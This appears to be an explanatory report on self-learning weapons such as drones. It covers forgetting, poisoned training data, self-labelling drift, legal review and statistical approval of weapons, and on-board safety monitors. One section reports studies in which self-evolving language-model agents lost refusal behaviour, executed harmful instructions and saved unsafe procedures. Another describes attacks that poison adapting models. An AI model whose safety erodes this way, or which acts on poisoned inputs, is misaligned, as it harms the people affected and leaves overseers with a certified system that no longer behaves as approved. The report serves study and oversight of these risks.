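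An uneven mix of objects can severely impair software that learns quickly. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports tests in which image classifiers adjusted themselves while processing deliberately degraded pictures. With a balanced mix of pictures, the models effectively used only slightly fewer categories. When the mix kept shifting and learning was fast, one established method collapsed in four of eight runs. With slower learning, it collapsed in none of three. The paper's own stabilising technique prevented collapse in every run, so engineers can reduce this risk.

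The models' stated confidence was a poor indicator of failure. In a related test with a fixed but uneven mix, the unprotected model collapsed in two of three runs, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. An operator who trusted that confidence figure would have been badly misled.

### Forgetting old skills

Forgetting can begin within a single mission: two cold decoys were enough to make the example drone ignore real launchers with cold engines.

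*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) measured forgetting in radar signal recognition, a task that matters to armed forces. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds the research hub that supported the work. The researchers divided 54 radar waveforms into ten groups and trained a network on one group after another, comparing 18 methods of continual learning. They scored each method with F1, which combines how many signals of each type the model finds with how often its labels are right, up to a perfect score of 100 per cent. The table gives the results when the model saw each new signal only once.

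| Training method | F1, group known | F1, group unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updating, one group after another | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| Best existing continual-learning method | 62.8% | 38.4% |
| Training on all the data so far, old and new | 68.1% | 69.8% |

In the middle column, the software is given the group each signal belongs to, out of ten, and only has to choose within that group. A weapon would normally have to work without that information. Plain updating then fails quickly, with the score falling from about 65 per cent after the first group to about 4 per cent by the fourth.

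The best methods kept some old signals and mixed them into the new training. The 5,120 stored signals took up only about 20 megabytes, which a small drone could easily carry. Even so, when the group was unknown, the best existing method closed only a little over half the gap between plain updating and training on everything. Conditions in the experiment were also easier than they would be in a war, because the signals were synthetic, every label was correct, and the software was told when a waveform was new.

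Other kinds of model also forget, though by very different amounts. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), an image classifier's accuracy on its first task fell from 93.3 to 66.9 per cent after it learned a second. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) describes a language model whose accuracy on an old task fell from 100 to 5.4 per cent, but only to 97.8 per cent when its training included old examples.

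Forgetting shows up when a weapon fails a test it used to pass. During missions, forgetting can go unnoticed for a long time, because a drone may lose its ability to recognise an ambulance weeks before it next sees one.

### Data planted by an enemy

An enemy controls much of what the drone sees. If the enemy knows that two cold decoys teach the drone to ignore cold engines, it can sacrifice two decoys and then keep its real launchers' engines off. Ayeza Areej warns in Homeland Security Newswire that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare could create weaknesses in how a weapon adapts. Deception also works against a frozen recogniser, but only a learning weapon can keep making the resulting errors after the deception ends.

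The effect may even appear later, when the model learns from data that nobody has tampered with. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, ran 4,480 simulations with three continual-learning methods on handwritten digits and small photographs. In one type of attack, they tampered with a single round of learning, then measured how well the model learned a different category in a later, clean round. Accuracy on that category fell by up to 62 per cent for the digits and 40 per cent for the photographs. Tests straight after the tampered round could easily miss such an attack, because the model had not yet been trained on the affected category.

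Kluss and Bunzel altered the whole round, which an enemy could do to a weapon only by getting into its training system. An enemy who can only arrange the scene in front of the camera has less power, and researchers disagree about how much. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) summarises earlier attacks in which a small fraction of malicious inputs misdirected a model that was adapting in use. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such studies had often given the attacker unrealistic advantages. They tested existing attacks under stricter assumptions and found the models more robust than researchers had believed. After a successful attack, the drone would sharply change how it treats one kind of object once it has visited one area, while its other results stay normal.

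### Learning from unverified judgements

A weapon that learns in use has no engineers to label its images, so it has to label its own results. If its assessment software mistakes a burning lorry for a burning launcher, that error becomes a training label. The update rule then gives more weight to the lorry's features, and the next similar lorry gets a higher score as a launcher.

War makes this worse because there is often no reliable record of what a munition hit. The explosion destroys much of the evidence, the drone flies on, and jamming may stop it from sending pictures. The wreck is usually on enemy-held ground. After the reported attack near Bakhmut, the team had only footage taken later. The record is also one-sided, because if the drone ignores a real launcher, no explosion follows and nobody corrects the mistake.

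The example drone's mistakes can compound, because they add false successes to the labels it learns from. Suppose it attacks every vehicle it flags, and the assessment software logs a success for 90 per cent of the real targets hit and 60 per cent of the other vehicles hit (these rates are also invented). With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, about 26 per cent of the logged successes are false. With a mistake rate of 3 per cent, about 51 per cent are false.

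More experience would not necessarily help. The score is a forecast of the reward, so with repeated updates it approaches the average reward logged. If the software logs a success for 60 per cent of the lorries hit, the score for such lorries will settle near 0.6, above the drone's threshold of 0.3. If the software assessed the hits accurately, the score would fall towards zero. The learning procedure works correctly in both cases, but in the first it learns from wrong labels.

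Computer scientists have studied the same loop in image and text models that learn from their own guesses. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) described how errors accumulate as such models keep adapting. In *Less is More* (2024), a method based on Tent, a widely used technique, ended with a 60.9 per cent error rate on a set of degraded pictures, which the paper attributes to low-quality labels that the method did not filter out. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports collapses from the same cause in models that answer questions about text.

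In a weapon, the clearest sign of drift would be a logged hit rate that stays high while the real hit rate falls. Staff would notice the gap only if someone checked the wrecks independently of the drone's software.

### What happened to language-model agents

The most direct evidence of safety loss during self-improvement comes from agents built on language models. Besides the customer-service agent, Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent that spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and saving strategies from them. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests in a standard test fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, although the weights of its language model had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9 per cent. In another experiment, software redesigned an agent's working procedure to improve its coding. The new procedure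 looked harmless (it made three attempts and combined them), but the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave agents experience of harmless tasks only, then tested them on dangerous ones. In simulated household-robot tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o carried out 21.2 per cent of harmful instructions before gaining this experience and 27.9 per cent afterwards. When the researchers replaced its memories of the tasks with extra instructions of equal length, it carried out 23.4 per cent, so the content of the memories explained most of the rise. The memories described how to finish tasks but contained little about when to stop. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests.

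Better performance can hide a loss of safety. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods on a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks. Every combination saved at least some unsafe procedures, and 15 later caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests. Learning also made the agents more useful on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, though not necessarily the same ones. A buyer who compared only usefulness would have ranked some dangerous agents highly.

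These percentages don't apply to a weapon's target recogniser. Language models are trained to refuse some requests, whereas the example drone only scores pictures and has no refusal behaviour that could weaken. Most of these agents also changed by saving text or code while their weights stayed fixed, which is closer to self-evolution than to the drone's small weight adjustments. The results would apply more directly to a language-model agent that proposed targets to a commander's staff.

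The drone's record is also one-sided, because it learns only from its attacks and has no entries for the times when holding fire was right. Whether this makes it more willing to attack depends on how the software assesses each attack. The drone becomes more selective, as it did with the decoys, if the software logs wrong attacks as failures, but it loses that correction if the software logs them as successes.

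### Drift compared with an ageing fixed model

A weapon with frozen software can still become less accurate when battlefield conditions change. If lorry drivers start hanging nets over their vehicles to hide from drones, the pre-set drone's mistake rate could also rise from 1 to 3 per cent. The share of real targets among the vehicles it flags would then fall to 39 per cent without any learning. Rabie and colleagues argue that radar waveforms are multiplying faster than engineers can rebuild classifiers from scratch.

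A system can also keep learning without collapsing. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) describes a test of three adapting image classifiers on a long stream of pictures with six kinds of degradation, in which none steadily lost accuracy. One classifier, which used Tent, was 74.4 per cent accurate when it first met a type of visual noise and 76.4 per cent accurate when that noise returned after a long gap. The poor result in *Less is More* came from a method of the same family on a different set of pictures, so a technique's record in one setting is a poor guide to how it will perform in another.

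Evaluators choosing between a learning weapon and a fixed one would need to run both on the same data and count the mistakes of each. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) did this with language-model agents in *SEABench*, pairing each agent that could update itself with a copy that couldn't. The updating agents completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks and the fixed copies 35.7 per cent. The updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the copies failed none, but this comparison is biased because the researchers had searched for cases where only the updating agent failed. A fairer count includes every candidate task they tried, though these also came from a search for failures. On this count, the updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the copies 833 (24 per cent). Only the updating agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. Learning therefore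 seems to have removed some failures while adding about twice as many, although some of the differences will be due to chance.

For the example drone, a frozen copy could score the same sensor data without controlling any munitions. People would then have to establish what each vehicle really was, including the vehicles that the drone left alone. Evaluators would need both the original test recordings and fresh ones from the field:

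| Learning version against frozen copy, original test | Same comparison, fresh recordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | Better | Learning is helping |
| Worse | Better | It has adapted to new conditions and forgotten old ones |
| No worse | Worse | False or planted labels, or too narrow a run of experience |
| Worse | Worse | Learning is doing general damage |

The comparison should also include a third version that engineers had recently retrained. Even then, counting misidentified targets would not reveal a growing tendency to select launchers beside homes, because those launchers are real. Evaluators would also have to estimate the civilian harm from each attack the drone proposed.

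Checking a drone's mistake rate takes a large sample. Among 300 vehicles known not to be targets, a drone with a mistake rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about three, and one with a rate of 3 per cent about nine. If evaluators failed any drone that wrongly flagged seven or more, they would catch the worse drone about 80 per cent of the time and wrongly fail the better one about 3 per cent of the time. To run the same test on ambulances alone, they would need recordings of about 30,000 vehicles if one vehicle in 100 is an ambulance. A drone that updates after every attack would be following a different rule by the time they had collected and labelled those recordings.

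## Testing and approving a weapon that keeps changing

Officials approve a specific version of a weapon for use in stated conditions. They need a description of those conditions, a version that stays the same between testing and use, and evidence that this version fails rarely enough. Testing the example drone only in daylight over open country gives little evidence of how it will perform in a town at night. If the recogniser has changed since the tests, the results are for an earlier version of the weapon.

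How rare a weapon's failures must be is a policy choice. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) treats minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. It does not require eliminating them at the expense of the mission.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. Article 36 sets no deadline, test method or maximum failure rate. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish its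 findings. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews of weapons and of modifications to them.

The lawyers' last question is whether a commander can direct the drone at air-defence vehicles. Answering it requires test results that show how often the drone mistakes a lorry for one.

A 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross extends legal reviews to weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. The guide doesn't specify how large a learned change must be to require a new review. Requiring one for every change to the software's weights would mean reviewing the self-optimising drone after each attack, while never requiring one would mean that an approved drone could come to attack almost anything. A more workable rule is to require a new review when a change could alter the answer to a question the lawyers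 asked.

By that standard, learning to ignore cold decoys would not need a new review if it had no other effect. But in the earlier example, the same two updates also pushed a warm lorry's score above the attack threshold. That directly affects distinction, so the drone would need a new review. A self-evolving drone that adds generators to its targets has a new target profile, so for the purpose of review it is plainly a new weapon. In both cases, someone has to notice the change before a lawyer can assess it.

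### How many trials an approval needs

Suppose officials want the drone to attack fewer than one in 1,000 of the vehicles it should spare. This standard is invented, and is much stricter than the 1 per cent mistake rate in the earlier examples. In each trial, testers show the drone one such vehicle, and a decision to attack counts as a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a drone that misses the standard to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

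(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone meets the standard. At that confidence level, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. If each update leaves time for only 500 trials, they can show at best that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent.

The last column of the table applies each bound to a flight past 200 civilian lorries.

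| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Lorries wrongly attacked per flight at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

The drone tested 500 times may be as safe as the one tested 2,995 times, but 500 tests are too few for its approvers to rule out that it would attack a civilian lorry on most flights.

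A clean record is also hard to achieve. A drone that fails once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as the standard allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without failure. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,740 trials for the same confidence. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a substandard drone will pass by luck. If engineers submit 20 versions in turn, each slightly less reliable than the standard requires, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

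The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Fifteen flights past 200 lorries would yield 3,000 results, but software that misidentifies one lorry is likely to misidentify others on the same road on the same wet morning, so the results count for far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Simulation can supply enough trials cheaply, as long as the software misidentifies simulated lorries about as often as real ones.

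### When earlier evidence still counts

Testers usually have results from an earlier version of the weapon. Suppose the old version passed 2,995 trials without a failure and the new one has passed 500. If testers can combine the two sets of trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the new version's failure rate is below 0.09 per cent. If they can count only the new trials, that upper bound is seven times higher, at about 0.6 per cent. Combining the trials is justified only if the new version fails no more often than the old one, which is much of what the new trials were meant to establish.

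Part of that assumption can be replaced by a measurement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's guidance on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, mentions differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar programs and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. Let d be the share of vehicles on which the old and new recognisers disagree. If the old version correctly spares a vehicle, the new one can attack it only by disagreeing. So

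p_new ≤ p_old + d.

Testers can measure d, the rate at which the old and new versions disagree, without identifying each vehicle, and the drone should spare almost all vehicles in ordinary traffic. If the two versions agree on 10,000 independent recordings of this traffic, d is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Adding this to the old version's bound of 0.1 per cent gives a bound of 0.13 per cent for the new version. The confidence falls to 90 per cent because either bound could be wrong. If the versions disagree on 80 recordings, people need to examine only those 80.

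The recordings must still resemble the places where the drone will fly next. After learning on a closed military road, the drone might make the same decisions as its earlier version on every recording from that road and still attack buses elsewhere.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has required the armed services to reuse some evidence when approving weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the directive, which he signed on 28 September 2026. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and approvers must use test results that another service has already accepted. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need. Some details may have changed, because Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected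 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

Sharing test results between armed services makes sense when a weapon's software is fixed, because every copy behaves alike. Two self-optimising weapons that left the factory identical could differ after a week at different bases, and one service could then learn little about its own weapon from the other's results.

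### What US policy requires after a change

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires further data collection after a weapon has passed its initial operational test, and fresh testing of any later change, to make sure that critical safety features still work. The testing must look for new "operating states". Each new or revised state needs its own tests, to the extent that the Pentagon's test office directs, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

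How this applies to learning depends on what counts as an operating state, which the department defines loosely as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. If that status includes the weights, the self-optimising drone enters a new state after every attack. If the term covers only modes such as searching and attacking, learning may never create a new state. The more general requirement to test "any further changes" still seems to apply, but testers can meet it only if the drone stops changing while they work.

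Under a separate rule, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside what the officials approved before. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the retesting rules.

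Before fielding a weapon, the department's officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to fix unintended behaviour. This requirement suits a weapon that is retrained between flights much better than one that learns during them.

The 2024 test manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often engineers train a model, including whether they do so during the tests. Testers must keep some data hidden from developers, record changes between software versions, and support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual also warns that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so approving a training procedure does not amount to approving every model it produces.

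But the Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and generative AI from the manual until test methods for them mature. The manual is the Pentagon's most detailed guidance on testing military AI, yet it does not cover weapons that learn from rewards, such as the self-optimising drone, which need it most. The directive still covers them.

Neither document appears to have a newer edition. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update, which rules out a revision in 2025. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump then ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The order was issued on 5 June and puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.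 The update was still pending when Tan wrote about it on 24 July, and no new edition seems to have become public since the deadline of 3 September. The defence department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has also been writing a guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development.

A newer software rule is relevant to self-redesign. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Development teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. The rule addresses programmers who use AI tools. If it also applied to a weapon that rewrote its own targeting code, a person would have to approve each change, so the weapon could not legally be self-evolving. It is less clear whether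 the rule would cover the self-optimising drone, which alters weights and writes no code.

### A smaller test office

Much of the retesting depends on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons work. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The office had 94 people, so the order cut it by about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, instead counted authorised civilian posts, which were to fall from 126 to 30, or by about three-quarters.

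Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the GAO's findings. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Staff told the auditors that they were now responsible for more programmes, often outside their fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap matters for weapons that recognise radar signals. The GAO identified a higher risk that faults would go undocumented, but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops unnoticed.

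The office has also put its annual reports behind a login for defence staff, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (August 2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, but the change makes it harder for anyone outside the government to find out whether a weapon was retested after an update.

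An office with fewer people can still supervise a weapon that changes once a year, but it would struggle with one that changed every week, even if every change were an improvement.

### Three ways to approve a changing weapon

| Approach | What officials approve | When a change takes effect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze each version | One fixed version | After new tests and a new approval | The enemy adapts faster than officials can approve updates |
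| Approve a range in advance | Permitted changes and the tests they must pass | As soon as it passes those tests | A dangerous version lies inside the range |
| Monitor and withdraw | A starting version and limits on its behaviour | At once | The weapon does harm before anyone notices |

#### Freezing each version

Civil aviation regulators have mostly chosen to freeze the software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. That year the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in use, from "learning" AI, which does. Neither agency has set out a general route for approving an airliner whose safety-critical software learns in flight. NASA's adaptive F-15 was a research aircraft and did not need that kind of approval.

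Airliners must also meet a safety standard too high to prove by trials alone. For large aircraft, regulators set the limit at one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely on backup systems and close analysis of the design. If the design changes in flight, that analysis may no longer apply.

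Freezing a weapon for approval makes its military user wait for updates. In the earlier example, the army lost 15 hits for each day without an update, so it would lose 630 during a six-week approval. Officials under that pressure have a reason to accept 500 trials where they once demanded 2,995.

#### Approving a range of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then introduce changes that follow the approved plan without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A plan might let a company retrain software that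 finds fractures on X-rays, provided that the retrained software still finds a set share of them in a test. The guidance also allows plans to include changes that software makes automatically.

The drone's two-feature recogniser shows how officials could check a range. Suppose they let the weight on shape vary between 0.35 and 0.8 and the weight on heat between 0 and 0.1, with the attack threshold fixed at 0.3. The warm lorry, with a shape value of 0.2 and a heat value of 1, gets its highest score when both weights are at their upper limits:

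0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.26.

No permitted version attacks this lorry, but all of them attack a warm launcher because it scores at least 0.35. The limits slow the learning, so the drone now hits three cold decoys before it ignores them, one more than the unrestricted version, but protecting the lorry is worth the extra munition.

The same check works for a larger model if engineers freeze everything except its last layer and that layer is a simple weighted sum. For each test picture, testers set every adjustable weight to whichever of its limits gives the highest score. This shortcut doesn't work if all the weights in a deep network can change. Even the simple check covers only the pictures in the test set, and a lorry with a higher shape value could still fool the drone.

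Advance approval is easier in medicine than in war because doctors can often check later whether the software was right, for example with a second scan, and nobody fakes fractures to mislead it. The drone has neither advantage. Storing a set of test pictures on board would help, since the drone could reject any new weights that failed the test. But software that repeatedly tries new weights against the same pictures may eventually pass by luck, and an enemy who captured the drone could study the pictures.

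#### Monitoring and withdrawing approval

Officials could also approve a starting version, let it learn, and withdraw the approval if its behaviour changes too much. Suppose the drone's failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Supervisors would need to check its decisions on 299 civilian vehicles to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If the drone is already attacking the targets it selects, that failure destroys a civilian vehicle, perhaps with people inside.

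Supervisors can get an earlier warning by counting the vehicles the drone flags, even if they don't know which flags are correct. When the drone's mistake rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent in the previous section, the number of vehicles it flagged rose from about 29 to about 48 in every 1,000. At the 1 per cent rate, chance alone would seldom push the count above 40, so an alarm set at that level would catch the change. It would also sound if the enemy brought up more launchers, and it would miss a drift towards launchers beside homes.

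The US rules already combine monitoring with separate approval of major changes. The directive requires a monitoring regime to be in place before fielding, and the manual requires test organisations to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to earlier versions. Monitoring is clearly worthwhile as a supplement to testing, even for a weapon that doesn't change. But if it replaces testing, civilians near the drone bear the risk of each untested version.

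### Whether certification loses its meaning

In a September 2026 article for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ayeza Areej argues that adaptive weapons expose a weakness in certification. Developers can test a static system in known scenarios, measure its performance and find its weak points, so commanders can judge whether to rely on it. A certificate establishes that the system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. An adaptive weapon later meets conditions that its testers did not create, and changes in response. Areej concludes that its approval "may become less meaningful" as it keeps learning.

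The argument is weak when people freeze each version of a weapon and approve it before use, because the certificate then always describes the version in use. New conditions can still make the certificate a poor guide to how the weapon will behave, but commanders can at least compare those conditions with the ones in the test report.

If officials approve a range of changes, the argument gets stronger as the range gets larger. The certificate for the drone with two limited weights remains meaningful after any amount of learning, because testers checked the worst permitted version for each test picture. Areej is right about a deep network in which every weight can change, because officials have then approved many versions that nobody has examined.

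Her argument is strongest against relying on monitoring alone. In that case, the certificate covers the alarm and the software version at take-off, and after the first update it covers only the alarm. For a self-evolving weapon, the certificate may not hold even for the alarm, because the software could change its structure in ways the alarm's designers never considered.

Areej also asks who would answer for an adaptive weapon that attacked a civilian vehicle: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model, or the authority that certified it. The answer depends on which of the three approaches is used. With frozen versions, the approving officials are responsible for accepting a known version on the evidence they had. Officials who approve a range in advance take responsibility for every version inside it, which should make them wary of approving a wide range.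 With monitoring alone, each of the five could plausibly blame a change that happened after their work was done.

She doesn't rule out states approving such weapons, but she wants limits on where and when they operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to intervene, deactivate them or assess them again. These measures would keep an approval meaningful for longer, provided they work without a radio link. A jammed drone can't receive an order withdrawing its approval, so the means of stopping it must be on board.

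## Limits enforced from outside the learning software

A run-time monitor is separate, fixed software that checks each action a weapon's main software proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. It runs on board, so it keeps working when the enemy jams the radio link. It also makes a weapon that keeps changing easier to retest. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers need not verify the monitor again when the main software changes, but that they still need some confidence in that software to begin with.

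### A learner, a monitor and a backup

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers devised the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The airliner runs a complex controller and a secondary one, which follows the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

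The backup can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. The example drone's backup only has to turn away from the edge of the box and then fly in circles. It doesn't have to find or attack anything.

The difficulty is knowing when to switch, since the monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

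Let x be the drone's state (its position, speed and heading), u the action that the learning software proposes, b the backup action, and F(x, u) the state that u would lead to a moment later. Let S be the set of safe states, meaning those from which the backup can keep the drone within its limits for the rest of the flight. The monitor's rule is:

apply u if F(x, u) is in S; otherwise apply b.

If the drone starts in S, it stays there, because any action the monitor accepts leads to another state in S, and the backup keeps the drone in S by definition. This argument doesn't depend on the learning software's weights, so it holds for both the self-optimising drone and the pre-set one. It does require sensors that measure x correctly, an accurate model F, and a backup that performs as expected.

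Engineers can work out S before the flight, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as a circle well inside the box. The second method works even if nobody has verified the backup software. If the backup fails to produce a safe plan, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed the check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, applied this method to simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

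### The edge of the box

Suppose the example drone is flying straight at the northern edge of its box at 40 metres per second, and its backup is a level turn at a 45-degree bank. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of such a turn, where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle:

R = v² / (g tan φ) = 40² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 163 m.

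A quarter turn leaves the drone flying parallel to the edge, but 163 metres closer to it. If half a second passes before the turn takes effect, the drone covers another 20 metres. Its estimate of its own position may also be wrong by 30 metres. With τ for the delay and e for the position error, the monitor must start the turn at a distance of

D = R + vτ + e = 163 + 20 + 30 = 213 m.

A drone 100 metres from the edge has not yet broken any rule, but it will certainly cross if it is heading straight out. If it approaches at 30 degrees to the edge, it needs much less room, about 62 metres. A wind of 10 metres per second towards the edge would carry the drone about 74 metres further out during the delay and turn, which is more than the delay and position error combined add to the distance. Singletary and colleagues left wind out of their model.

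Jamming matters even though the monitor needs no radio link to an operator, because the enemy can also jam satellite navigation. The drone must then estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the error in that estimate grows over time. The table uses an invented growth rate of 2 metres per second.

| Time without satellite navigation | Position error | Distance at which the turn must start | Part of the 100 km² box still usable |
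|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 30 m | 213 m | 92 km² |
| 5 minutes | 630 m | 813 m | 70 km² |
| 20 minutes | 2,430 m | 2,613 m | 23 km² |
| 40 minutes | 4,830 m | 5,013 m | None |

A well-designed monitor would therefore shrink the usable area as the error grew, and end the mission before that area disappeared. If the monitor kept using a 30-metre error, the drone could stray 600 metres outside the box after five minutes.

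False navigation signals are worse than missing ones, because nothing prompts the drone to increase its estimate of the position error. If the enemy shifts the drone's apparent position by a kilometre, the monitor still works as designed but enforces the boundary in the wrong place, and the drone can fly up to 970 metres outside the real one. A second way of measuring position, such as a camera that compares the ground with a map, could reveal the error.

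### Barrier functions and shields

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A control barrier function lets the monitor intervene gradually. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, the monitor requires

dh/dt + k h ≥ 0,

where k is a positive number that engineers choose. The drone may use up its safety margin, but only at a rate in proportion to what remains. Among the actions that meet the condition, the monitor picks the one closest to the learning software's proposal.

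For the drone, h can be the distance to the edge minus the room the drone needs to turn, including the allowances for delay and position error. When the drone flies straight at the edge, the condition requires a turn rate of at least (v − kh)/R. With k at 0.2 per second, the monitor requires no turn at 413 metres from the edge, a turn of 7 degrees per second at 313 metres, and the full 14 degrees per second at 213 metres. The drone turns more smoothly than under Simplex, but the monitor starts to intervene up to 200 metres earlier.

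Shielding applies the same idea to software that learns from rewards by blocking unsafe actions. If the drone's software chooses among "continue", "turn" and "release a munition", a shield can remove the last option whenever the drone is outside its permitted area. A shield can also operate during training, so the software can learn to avoid crashes without crashing an aircraft. Engineers could instead deduct reward for unsafe actions, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this provides no guarantees once the system is in use.

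### The F-16 and the ground

The best evidence that such a monitor can work comes from a system that monitors jets flown by human pilots. Between 1992 and 2004, 24 people died in 34 accidents in which a US Air Force F-16 flew into the ground under its pilot's control, according to DefenceTalk. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in autumn 2014. It continually predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a terrain map. If the jet will soon have too little room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

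In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. His jet dropped from above 17,000 to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

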